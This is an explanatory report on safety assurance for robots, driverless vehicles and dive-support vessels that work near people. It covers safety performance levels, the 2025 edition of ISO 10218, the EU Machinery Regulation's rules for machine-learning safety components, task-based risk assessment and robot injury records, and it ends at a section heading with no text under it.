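# Safety assurance for autonomous machines that share a workspace with people

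## Background: what has to be shown before a machine may work beside people

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that outsiders can check, that a machine is acceptably safe for the people near it. For most of the history of industrial robots, safety depended largely on fences that kept people away from the machines. Robot arms, warehouse vehicles, automated cars and uncrewed vessels now move within reach of people, with no barrier between them. The evidence therefore has to show that the machine's brakes work, that its sensors detect people, and that it responds correctly when they do.

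### Three people near a machine

A picker in a warehouse collects goods from shelves while driverless vehicles carry racks across the same floor. She steps out of an aisle carrying a box as a vehicle approaches. Her training and knowledge of the usual routes help protect her, and she can often step back if the vehicle is slow. But the box hides part of the floor, she cannot tell whether the vehicle has detected her, and after a few months she may have stopped looking. Over-familiarity is the most common problem among people who program and maintain robots, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical guide from OSHA, the US workplace regulator. There is little reason to expect a picker in a hurry to be less prone to it.

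One night in 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a computer-controlled Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Pedestrians can look, wait, and cross where drivers expect them to. But they have no training on the machine and no stop button, and when software is driving, they cannot judge from a driver's face whether the car will give way.

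A diver under a ship depends on an umbilical, the bundle of hoses and cables that supplies breathing gas, hot water and a voice line. Many diving ships hold their place by dynamic positioning (DP), in which a computer continually adjusts thrusters, a type of propeller, to counter wind and current. The diver can carry a reserve bottle and watch where the umbilical lies, but he cannot switch off a thruster or pull against one. *Near-miss* (2005), a notice from the marine contractors' trade association IMCA, describes an incident with a propeller on a lift boat, a work platform that raises itself on legs. The propeller was turning only slowly, but it drew in more than 20 metres of umbilical in under a minute and then severed it. By then the diver was less than 6 metres from the propeller, in water 7½ metres deep, but he surfaced unharmed.

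### The fence, and why shared workspaces give it up

Traditional industrial robots work in cells and cages away from people, according to *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview by NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research. A fence with a gate surrounds the robot arm. Opening the gate triggers a switch, called an interlock, that stops the arm.

The switch only has to detect whether the gate is open. If it is, the arm stops, regardless of who came in, which way they are walking or whether they are bending down. An inspector can test this by opening the gate. The safeguard still fails if people can bypass it. OSHA describes a worker who entered a robot's space during automatic operation and was pinned between the arm and a post, possibly because the perimeter guarding let people in without triggering a stop.

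Shared workspaces have no fence because the job puts people and machines in the same place. Pickers work at shelves on the same floor as the vehicles, pedestrians use the same streets as cars, and a diver's hoses may lead back to the ship. The case for removing the fence is often weaker in factories. OSHA suggests asking whether the person's presence is integral to the task, and whether the person and robot must work on the same piece at the same time. If both answers are no, there is little reason to remove the fence.

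### The working vocabulary

The European Union's Machinery Regulation legally defines several of the basic terms. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from Pilz, which makes safety controls. The regulation excludes seagoing ships and most road vehicles, but its terms suit them too.

A *hazard* is a potential source of injury, such as a half-tonne vehicle moving through a picking aisle. *Risk* combines how bad the injury could be with how likely it is. The same vehicle at the same speed poses less risk in an aisle that pickers enter twice a day than in one they cross every few minutes. An *exposed person* is anyone the machine could injure, whether or not they work with it, including a night cleaner whom the vehicle's route planners did not consider.

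A *safety function* is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Stopping a vehicle when someone comes too close is a safety function, but choosing the shortest route to the packing station is not, because a failure there only delays a parcel. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks the machine's behavior while it works and overrides it when a safety condition is about to be broken. For example, if a robot arm is meant to slow down whenever a worker enters an outer zone, a monitor checks the arm's actual speed and stops it if it exceeds the reduced limit, whatever the main program has commanded.

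The *safe state* is the condition that the control system puts the machine into when something goes wrong. For a robot arm, this usually means standing still. For a ship holding its position above divers, shutting off the thrusters may be dangerous. IMCA's *Serious DP diving incident* (2013) describes a case in which two divers were working in 90 metres of water when a data link in the ship's positioning system jammed. The affected modules went into their fail-safe condition of zero thrust, as designed, and the ship drifted 240 metres. One diver's umbilical snagged on the steelwork and broke, cutting off his gas, heat and communications. He switched to his reserve supply and was unconscious when his colleague recovered him, but he survived.

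A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For the warehouse, the claim might be that a loaded vehicle always stops before it reaches a picker in the aisles of one named building, and the evidence might be braking tests on that building's floor. The stated places, conditions, tasks and people make up the *operating context*. If the owner moves the vehicles to a site with a wet loading dock, the original safety case no longer covers them.

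### How often a safety function may fail

The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function from performance level (PL) a, the weakest, to PL e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone. A parallel family of standards for electrical and electronic systems uses safety integrity levels (SILs). DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets the two scales side by side. The last column of the table below converts the failure rates into years of continuous operation.

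| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

PL d thus allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and PL e less than one per ten million. Such failures are very rare for a single machine, but they add up across a fleet. A thousand vehicles that each run 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, run 4.8 million hours a year in total. At the upper limit of PL d, the fleet would have about five dangerous failures of its stopping function every year, and at the upper limit of PL e, about one every two years. Such a failure injures someone only if a person gets in the way before the fault is detected,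 which is one reason automatic self-tests count towards the grade.

The performance level (PL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake. For a gate that stops a machine, DGUV adds together the failure rates of the door switch, the logic and the drives. If a scanner with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is connected to a braking circuit with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the whole function falls in the PL c band, even if the scanner alone is certified to a higher level.

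The grade a function needs depends on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether someone is in the danger zone often (more than once every 15 minutes) or for long (more than a twentieth of the operating time), and whether the person could still get clear. For example, a heavy vehicle that crosses a busy picking aisle could cause irreversible injury, and pickers are in the danger zone often or for long. Its stopping function needs PL d if pickers can usually step aside, and PL e if they hardly can. PL c would be enough in an aisle with two brief visits a day and room to step aside. Designers may go one grade lower if they can show that the hazardous event is improbable, for instance from the accident history of comparable machines.

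### The order of preference among protections

The European Union requires manufacturers first to eliminate or minimise hazards through design, then to add protective measures against those that remain, and only then to inform users about any remaining risks. Even a reliable control system is therefore not the first choice. For machines that work among people, the three steps become five.

1. Remove the hazard. After the 2005 near miss, the company involved recommended raising the lift boat until its propeller and rudder were entirely out of the water before anyone dives.
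2. Keep people and machine apart. A fence does this on land, and a short line can do it under water. Naval Safety Command's *Loss of Remotely Operated Vehicle* followed the destruction of a $450,000 underwater robot in a US Navy operation from a DP vessel. It calls for a tether too short to come within 10 feet of the nearest propulsion unit, as if a diver were on the end.
3. Slow or stop the machine before contact. This is speed and separation monitoring (SSM), which depends on a protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the machine can still stop in time; a standard formula gives its length.
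4. Limit the force. Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but keeps force and pressure below set limits for each part of the body. In OSHA's account, contact with sensitive regions such as the face, temples and throat remains something to prevent or avoid. A robot too light and weak to hurt anyone belongs under the first step, since its safety does not depend on a control system.
5. Warn and train. Signs, floor markings, procedures and protective clothing all belong here.

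Warnings come last because they work only if everyone heeds them every time. The road median in Tempe had four signs prohibiting crossing on foot, but it also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the city added four more signs after the crash and replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. The rocks are a step-two measure and are probably more effective than the signs.

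Not every step can protect every exposed person. The picker can benefit from all five. The pedestrian has had no training, and nobody can make a car harmless to touch at road speed, so she relies heavily on the third step. A thruster blade cannot be made harmless either, and the diver relies mostly on the first two. A manager quoted in IMCA's *New guidelines for DP diving and umbilical management* (2023) said "there is no room for error" in the length of umbilical that a diver may safely have near a thruster.

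### Did the part work, and was the behaviour right?

Performance levels measure reliability, such as how likely the brake is to work when needed. They do not establish adequacy, which is whether braking was the right response and whether the sensors detected the person at all. DGUV states that safety-related controls reduce risk only if the designer defined the safety function correctly from the outset.

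The Tempe crash shows that an automated car can be unsafe even when its hardware works. NTSB investigators examined the Volvo's brakes, lights, suspension and electrical systems and found no defect that could have affected its performance. The automated driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. At 39 mph, the speed at impact, a car travels almost 100 metres in that time, and with hard braking it can stop on a dry road in less than 30. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then variously as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It didn't determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking solely to make a crash less severe. It relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at her phone until about a second before impact.

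The NTSB also found, as Fortune (2019) reported, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Jaywalking is a clear case of *foreseeable misuse*, which is use the designer did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour. A more reliable brake would not have helped, because the software did not activate it.

Regulators are now pursuing the same kind of fault in cars on public roads. The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether a software fix by the robotaxi company Waymo worked, after reports continued of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo's recall filing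 reported no collisions. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into another developer, Avride, after 16 crashes. It cited possible "insufficient competence" (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*), a term that would not be used for a mechanical part such as a brake disc.

Older protective sensors were easier to assess because they did not have to identify what they detected. When something breaks a light curtain's beam, the machine stops, whatever the object is. A self-driving car could not get down a street if it braked for every object within its stopping distance, so its software has to classify objects and predict where they will go. Developers build much of that software by training it on examples. Engineers can list the ways a door switch fails and look up how often each occurs, but they have no comparable list of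 the postures, loads and clothing that a trained system might misread. The system's errors are also not independent. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so if one car misses a person, the others probably will too. A second identical channel in the same car is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

The European Union's list of safety components now includes machine-learning components that perform safety functions. Machines whose behaviour evolves must stay within a defined task and movement space, and their makers must make it possible to record safety-related software decisions and keep the records for a year. These rules do not establish how often the system fails to detect someone, which is the figure that matters most to a person in front of the machine.

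Counting failures in use is a slow way to get that figure. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous misses occur less than once per million hours, the upper limit of PL d, a developer needs about three million hours of representative operation without a dangerous miss. The upper limit of PL e requires thirty million hours, which would take the thousand-vehicle fleet above more than six years. A software update changes the system being tested, so the count starts again unless the developer can show that the earlier hours still apply.

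## Finding the laws and standards that apply

Before collecting evidence, a developer has to know which requirements the machine must meet and who is responsible for meeting them. That depends on where the machine will work, what kind of machine it is and who assembled it. A robot arm in a factory is subject to hundreds of pages of detailed requirements, while an underwater vehicle near a diver is subject to very few.

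### How laws, standards and guidance differ

A law binds everyone within its scope. For most machines in Europe, the main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It sets essential health and safety requirements in general terms and leaves the engineering to the manufacturer. For example, connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, but the manufacturer decides how to prevent it.

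Standards supply the engineering detail. Committees of experts write them, and nobody has to follow one unless a law or contract requires it. In Europe, once the European Commission has published the reference of a *harmonised* standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may take another route, but then has to show separately that the machine complies. For some high-risk categories, the other route also requires an examination by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

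Guidance carries even less legal weight. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation, described in the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) as "purely supportive and non-binding". When delegates at that meeting discussed whether the guide could settle an ambiguity about seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the text of the law. Industry guidance, such as IMCA's for diving, also has no legal force of its own, but a client can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

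The United States has no system of harmonised standards for robots. OSHA has no robot-specific rules and relies on general ones, including every employer's duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. A published standard is good evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, so an employer who ignores a voluntary standard still takes a legal risk.

### Who carries which duty

The maker of a robot arm has to design it safely and document how it behaves. The arm alone is *partly completed machinery*, because it has no tool and no task. An integrator adds the gripper, fixtures, sensors and program, and usually counts as the manufacturer of the finished machine under EU law. The employer has separate duties under workplace law, including choosing suitable equipment, maintaining it and training the people who work with it.

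The meaning of "operator" varies between industries. In the robot standard discussed below, the operator is the person who performs tasks with the robot, and the organisation responsible for running the robot is the "user". In shipping and road transport, the operator is often the company. Anyone reading a contract that assigns safety duties to "the operator" should check which meaning applies.

A manufacturer's duties can also pass to whoever modifies the machine. According to *EU Machinery Regulation*, a guide from the testing company Nemko, this happens when the manufacturer did not foresee the modification and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The duties include a new conformity assessment. An employer who swaps a robot's suction cup for a cutting tool could therefore become the robot's legal manufacturer.

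### ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot and is mainly for its maker. Part 2 is mainly for integrators and covers the application (the robot with its tool, workpiece, task and supporting equipment) and the cell in which the robot works.

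*ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223. It also covers the US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which adapts both parts. Canada was preparing to publish the material as Z434.

**Collaborative applications.** The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the two editions and found that the 2025 text defines only collaborative applications and collaborative tasks. The reason is that no test of an arm alone can show that people may safely work beside it. An arm that stops gently on contact may be harmless with a foam gripper but dangerous when it carries a sharp-edged sheet of steel.

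Much of the detail on collaboration comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016 to fill a gap in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. The specification covers speed and separation monitoring (SSM), power and force limiting (PFL), and hand-guided control, in which a person leads the robot by hand. ISO 10218 now includes this content, mostly in Part 2, which contains the method for calculating separation distances and the limits on contact force and pressure. Part 1 describes the capabilities the robot needs for each method.

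**Robot classes.** The 2011 edition required PL d reliability for all robots, while the 2025 edition divides them into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator weighing no more than 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag) and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions generally need only PL b. All other robots are Class II and generally need PL d. At the highest failure rate each grade allows, a PL b function fails dangerously ten times as often as a PL d function. This is tolerable only because a Class I robot is too weak to do much harm by itself, so the integrator still has to assess any dangerous tool it holds, such as a blade.

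Most robots will fall in Class II, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the compliance software maker IBF Solutions.

**Explicit safety functions.** Part 2 now lists almost every safety function that a robot application might have and gives each a default performance level. The default is PL d for a protective stop, which a scanner or light curtain triggers automatically, and for the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The default for an emergency stop is only PL c. This difference makes sense because the emergency stop is a backup that depends on someone reaching a button, while the protective stop may be all that keeps the arm from hitting a person. Designers can depart from a default if they carry out and document a more extensive risk assessment.

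Part 1 adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. It also requires the maker to state each safety function's performance level, failure rate and response time in the handbook. An integrator needs these figures to grade the whole chain from sensor to brake and to work out how far away a person must be when the robot starts to stop. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2011 edition required only general information on the safety-related controls.

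A smaller addition is the "normal stop", used, for example, at the end of a shift. It must bring the robot to rest without dropping its load, and is meant partly to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an ordinary off switch.

**Cybersecurity.** The 2011 edition did not cover cybersecurity. Makers must now assess whether an attack on the robot could create a safety risk. If it could, they must provide measures such as secure interfaces, user authentication and encrypted communication, and explain in the handbook what organisational precautions the user must take. The standard also covers the integrity of safety settings. For example, a technician might raise a speed limit during a repair and forget to restore it. The controller can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes when the settings change, and an inspector can compare it with the code recorded at commissioning.

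**Risk assessment.** The 2011 edition of Part 1 listed six areas that a risk assessment had to consider, such as unexpected start-up. The 2025 edition replaces the list with a requirement to follow ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment. It also extends the scope to reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The European Commission published the references of both parts of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, which made them harmonised standards, but only under the Machinery Directive. The Machinery Regulation repeals that directive on 20 January 2027, and the Commission must draw up a new list of standards under the regulation. In April 2026, reviewers were still finishing a check of about 670 standards for that list, and the Commission expected to attach restrictions to some of them, particularly where they do not cover new requirements on AI. An integrator selling a robot cell after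 20 January should check whether ISO 10218 is on the new list and what restrictions apply.

### Machine learning under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of products in a certain high-risk category to involve a notified body, even if they follow every available standard. The category includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, and machines with such systems built in. A camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops a vehicle when it detects one might be such a safety component.

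For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The assessment could therefore cover how well a warehouse vehicle detects people but not whether its brakes can stop it before it reaches them. The manufacturer has to make sure that detection and braking work together.

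The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Most developers train a person detector and freeze it before installing it, so it does not keep learning in use. Cristal Standards (2025), a blog on standards, reports an interpretation that still covers frozen models because their behaviour came from learning. That is a weak basis for a design decision, and the official guide does not yet settle the question. The Commission released a few chapters in November 2026, but the editors had not agreed on the one about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A manufacturer with a frozen model would be wise to ask a notified body early whether the model is covered, since finding out late that it is could delay the product's launch.

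The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some documents give 14 January, the date in the original text, which the EU corrected within days of publication (IBF Solutions, *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*). Industry groups asked to delay the cybersecurity and AI provisions, then dropped the request on AI. European trade unions opposed any delay, arguing that the danger of remote access to machines was already familiar under the old directive and that companies that had done nothing so far would not use extra time well.

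The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the January date unchanged, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment confirms. Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For up to eighteen months, therefore, a learned safety component will need a notified body's approval while the detailed AI requirements are not yet in force. In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, if any are available.

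Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. But if the new AI or cybersecurity requirements apply to a product, its manufacturer also needs to show that the product meets them, and may need a supplementary certificate.

### Which document governs which machine

The table is a starting point for machines used in the EU from January 2027. The standards and guidance in the middle column are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

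| Machine | Document to start with | Binding rule for this type of machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arm | ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Machinery Regulation |
| Warehouse vehicle | ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks | Machinery Regulation |
| Service robot | ISO 13482 | Machinery Regulation |
| Humanoid | ISO 10218 for industrial arm work; ISO 25785-1, in preparation, for balancing robots | Machinery Regulation, in general terms only |
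| Road vehicle | EU rules on automated driving systems; UL 4600 for the safety case | EU type-approval |
| Uncrewed surface vessel (USV) | International Maritime Organization's non-mandatory code for autonomous ships | NONE specific to autonomy; collision and flag-state rules apply |
| ROV near divers | IMCA guidance | NONE specific to ROVs; national diving law binds the diving contractor |

Road vehicles have the most direct control before sale, because European Union rules require approval of a fully automated vehicle's driving system as well as of the whole vehicle. The robot standard cannot simply fill the gaps for other machines, because the scope statement in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes underwater robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that designers of other robots can still apply the standard's safety principles.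 For an ROV, that might mean using the standard's method for grading a stop function while working out from scratch what a safe stop is in a current.

### Two common mistakes

The first mistake is to certify the arm and not the application. A factory buys an arm with PL d safety functions, marketed as collaborative, and installs it without a fence. The maker's documents may be correct, but they do not cover the gripper, the workpiece or the steel table against which the arm could trap a hand. The 2025 edition divides responsibility between maker and integrator more clearly. Part 1's list of significant hazards shrank from ten groups to seven because noise and hazards from the surroundings and added equipment are now the integrator's responsibility. These hazards go unassessed if nobody acts as integrator.

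The second is to combine two machines that each meet their own standard and assume that the combination is safe. For example, a mobile base that carries an arm may have a scanner that covers a flat area just above the floor. If the arm reaches 60 centimetres beyond the edge of the base at chest height, it can hit someone whose feet are still outside the area that triggers a stop. The speeds of the two machines also add up. If the arm moves forward at its reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second while the base drives forward at 1 metre per second, the tool approaches a person at 1.25 metres per second, five times the reduced speed limit.

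It is not fully clear whether ISO 10218 covers a robot arm on a mobile platform. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard's new definition of an industrial robot includes such an arm, but they also list applications involving mobile platforms among the exclusions. A reader's comment under The Robot Report's article suggests a plausible explanation, that the standard covers the arm's movements but not the hazards of driving. The same would hold for a humanoid in a factory. Whoever combines the machines should assess the combination as a new machine, including what happens if one stops and the other does not.

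### Do standards lag behind the technology?

The dates support the complaint that standards lag behind the technology. Fourteen years passed between editions of ISO 10218, while robots without fences became common. The new edition took another nineteen months to become a harmonised standard in Europe, under a law with less than five months left in force. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine tool industry, complained that the relevant cybersecurity standards would arrive too late for manufacturers to implement them. Even Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, said when the new edition came out that "we need safety standards that keep pace."

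Old standards can be too strict as well as too lax. The 2011 edition held a small, weak arm to the same reliability requirement as a machine that could kill someone, which gave manufacturers less reason to build weaker robots.

Legally, a standard sets a minimum, and the manufacturer must assess whatever it leaves out. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must assess risks even where no harmonised standard exists. They should base these assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also take account of the state of science and technology. A company whose humanoid falls on someone therefore cannot use the unfinished standard for balancing robots as a defence.

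An assessor needs agreed limits to judge a risk against. Before ISO/TS 15066, an assessor could identify that an arm might hit a worker's hand, but had no agreed figure for how hard a blow was acceptable, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same robot. The 2025 edition supplies most of those figures for a fixed arm, so the lag in standards now matters much more for software that has learned to detect people. The standards for robots set no limit on how often this software may miss someone, so the manufacturer has to propose a figure and justify it in the safety case.

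## Listing the hazards, with the injury records as a guide

Standards supply limits and default grades, but someone still has to work out how a particular machine could hurt the people around it. Safety engineers start from the tasks people do, because a list that starts from the machine's moving parts tends to miss cases such as a technician reaching past them to wipe a sensor.

### The procedure

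OSHA describes a task-based risk assessment that follows RIA TR R15.306, a technical report from the US robot industry association. OSHA's guide still refers to the 2012 edition of the US robot standard, but the basic procedure does not depend on the edition. Its first four steps produce the list of hazards:

1. Describe what the machine is for, how it normally runs, what else it may have to do and how people might misuse it. Mark out the space it can reach.
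2. List every task that anyone performs in or near that space, including installation, teaching (programming the robot's movements on the spot), cleaning, clearing jams and repair. Tasks unrelated to the robot count too, such as changing a lamp above the cell.
3. For each task, list who is present and what could injure each of them. Besides blows and crushing, the causes include burns, electric shocks, dropped loads, awkward lifting and slippery floors.
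4. For each combination of task and hazard, estimate how severe the injury could be, how often or how long the person is exposed, and whether they could sense the danger and get clear.

The team then chooses protections, checks them against the estimates, trains the workers and watches whether the protections work in practice. Each cell needs its own assessment, even if the equipment is identical, because one robot may be near a wall where it could trap someone and another may be next to a walkway.

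The list of people usually needs to be longer than the designer expects. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, including 49 from supervisors and 22 from janitors and cleaners. Temporary-help agencies employed 114 of the claimants, and 98 of those were working in factories. Agency workers often know the site less well and have had less safety training.

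People who do the work should help write the list of hazards, because they know which steps go wrong. They should also raise cases that sound silly. In Sprovieri's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment*, Jerry Perez of the robot maker FANUC America recalls a cell that truck cabs entered for processing. Gates kept people out, but someone asked what would happen if a person was sitting in the cab. The team thought nobody would do that, but installed a sensor to check for a person anyway.

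### One robot cell, task by task

In this example, an arm lifts hot plastic housings out of a moulding machine and lays them on a worktable, where a worker trims off the excess plastic. The table below uses the scales in RIA TR R15.306, as explained in Occupational Health & Safety's *A Simplified Method for Determining Residual Risk in RIA TR R15.306-2016* (2018). Severity is serious, moderate or minor. Exposure is high, low or prevented. Escape is likely, not likely or not possible.

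The ratings are illustrative and assume that no fence, sensor or procedure protects anyone yet. Exposure counts as high if someone comes within the machine's reach more than once every 15 minutes, the threshold given earlier for performance levels.

| Task | People present | What could happen | Severity | Exposure | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming parts at the table | Trimmer, perhaps from an agency | Arm traps fingers against the table | Serious | High | Not likely |
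| Clearing a jammed part | Machine operator | Mould closes or arm moves when the jam clears | Serious | Low | Not possible |
| Cleaning or adjusting a sensor | Technician; co-worker at the control panel | Robot restarts with the technician inside | Serious | Low | Not possible |
| Teaching a new path | Programmer | Arm moves the wrong way and pins the programmer | Serious | Low | Not likely |
| Replacing the gripper | Technician | Arm drops; technician strains their back | Serious | Low | Not likely |
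| Watching test cycles after a repair | Technician and operator | Technician steps in for a closer look | Serious | Low | Not likely |
| Sweeping up after the shift | Night cleaner | Cleaner slips on plastic pellets and hits the parked arm | Moderate | Low | Not likely |
| Changing the lamp overhead | Electrician | Arm knocks over the ladder | Serious | Low | Not possible |

Many robot deaths in the United States have happened during the rarer tasks. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in a national census of fatal work injuries. The descriptions of 24 mention maintenance, and 17 of those specify the kind. Of these 17 deaths, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The maintenance counts are minimums, because some descriptions were too brief to show what the victim was doing. A team that ranked the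 rows by exposure would spend most of its effort at the table instead, because only the trimmer has high exposure.

A technician may spend only ten minutes a month inside the cell, but the fence gives no protection during that time. The grading rules in ISO 13849-1 partly account for this by requiring PL d even when a person is rarely exposed to a risk of serious injury, if they have hardly any chance of escape.

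Different kinds of protection change different ratings. A less dangerous tool lowers severity. Moving the sensor outside the fence lowers exposure, since nobody has to go in to clean it. A fence or light curtain counts as preventing exposure altogether but leaves severity unchanged, because the arm would hit just as hard if someone got in. Emergency stops, warnings and training only improve the chance of escape, and a team may rely on them only after other measures have reduced the risk to low.

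A team should count the fence as protection only for tasks that people do outside it. The fence protects the night cleaner if she sweeps around the cell, but not the technician who works inside it. For sensor cleaning, the right protection may be *lockout*, in which the technician switches off the power and fits a personal padlock so that nobody else can switch it back on. For teaching the robot, the right protection is a manual mode at reduced speed with an *enabling device*, a hand-held switch that stops the robot if the programmer lets go or squeezes too hard, as a frightened person might.

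Some templates multiply the ratings to get a single score. *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022), from SafeWork NSW, the workplace regulator in New South Wales, Australia, uses scores of 1 to 3 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detecting the problem in advance. In one example, a collision with an arm scores 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Adding a laser scanner reduces the likelihood to 1 and the total to 6.

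Multiplying the scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection can put hazards in the wrong order. A very likely bruise with a cause that is hard to detect scores 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, which the template classes as high priority. An unlikely death with an easily detected cause scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, which is only medium. The template partly corrects for this with an instruction to give specific attention to any risk that scores 3 in any category. It is safer to sort by severity first and use the total only to rank hazards of similar severity.

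### What the injury records add

Past injuries can reveal hazards that a team has left off its list. US employers must report to OSHA any work injury that leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched these reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet.

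The researchers also analysed the written accounts to identify what people were doing, what set off each accident and what contributed to it, using preset categories and others that emerged from the text. They concluded that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, and that measures to limit harm after contact should focus on finger amputations. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* adds that pinching or pinning was among the most frequently reported mechanisms in accidents with stationary robots. In the moulding cell, a scanner that reliably detects a standing adult may still miss a hand reaching across the table, so the hazard list needs a separate row for the trimmer's hands.

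The Ohio claims cover milder injuries, and about 85% involved no more than seven days off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the claims, overexertion 21%, and falls, slips and trips 11%. A list confined to collisions would miss about two-fifths of the claims. Falls accounted for 30% of total costs. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so the table includes lifting a gripper and walking into a parked arm.

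Suresh and colleagues report that 75.7% of the Ohio claims involved robotic arms in collaborative applications. This figure is easy to misread because reviewers worked from accounts of one to three sentences and counted applications such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding as collaborative, although robots behind fences do all of those jobs too.

The study's reviewers coded 815 claims as collaborative but could establish that the robot had no cage in only 336 claims, so at least 479 of the "collaborative" claims lack that confirmation. The data also begin in 2001, several years before collaborative arms were widely on sale. The 75.7% figure is not evidence that collaborative arms cause three-quarters of robot injuries, or that they are more dangerous than fenced ones.

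Different definitions probably also explain why two counts of robot-related deaths differ. NIOSH (2017) reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, also at NIOSH, later found only 41 in a period two years longer. Both counts drew on the same census, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017).

NIOSH did not explain in its announcement how its researchers reached 61, but they may have included keyword matches that Layne would have rejected. Layne searched the descriptions for words such as "robot" and then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne excluded some cases because the word only described part of the victim's regular job. Keyword searches can overcount if no one checks the results. In OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, the keyword "robot" brings up 20 accidents from 2019 to early 2024, including one death from natural causes. In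 Ohio, reviewers started with 2,399 possible claims and rejected more than half.

NIOSH now uses the figure of 41. Even that may be too low, because Layne did not search for terms such as "manipulator" and some descriptions gave little detail.

### A death during a test run

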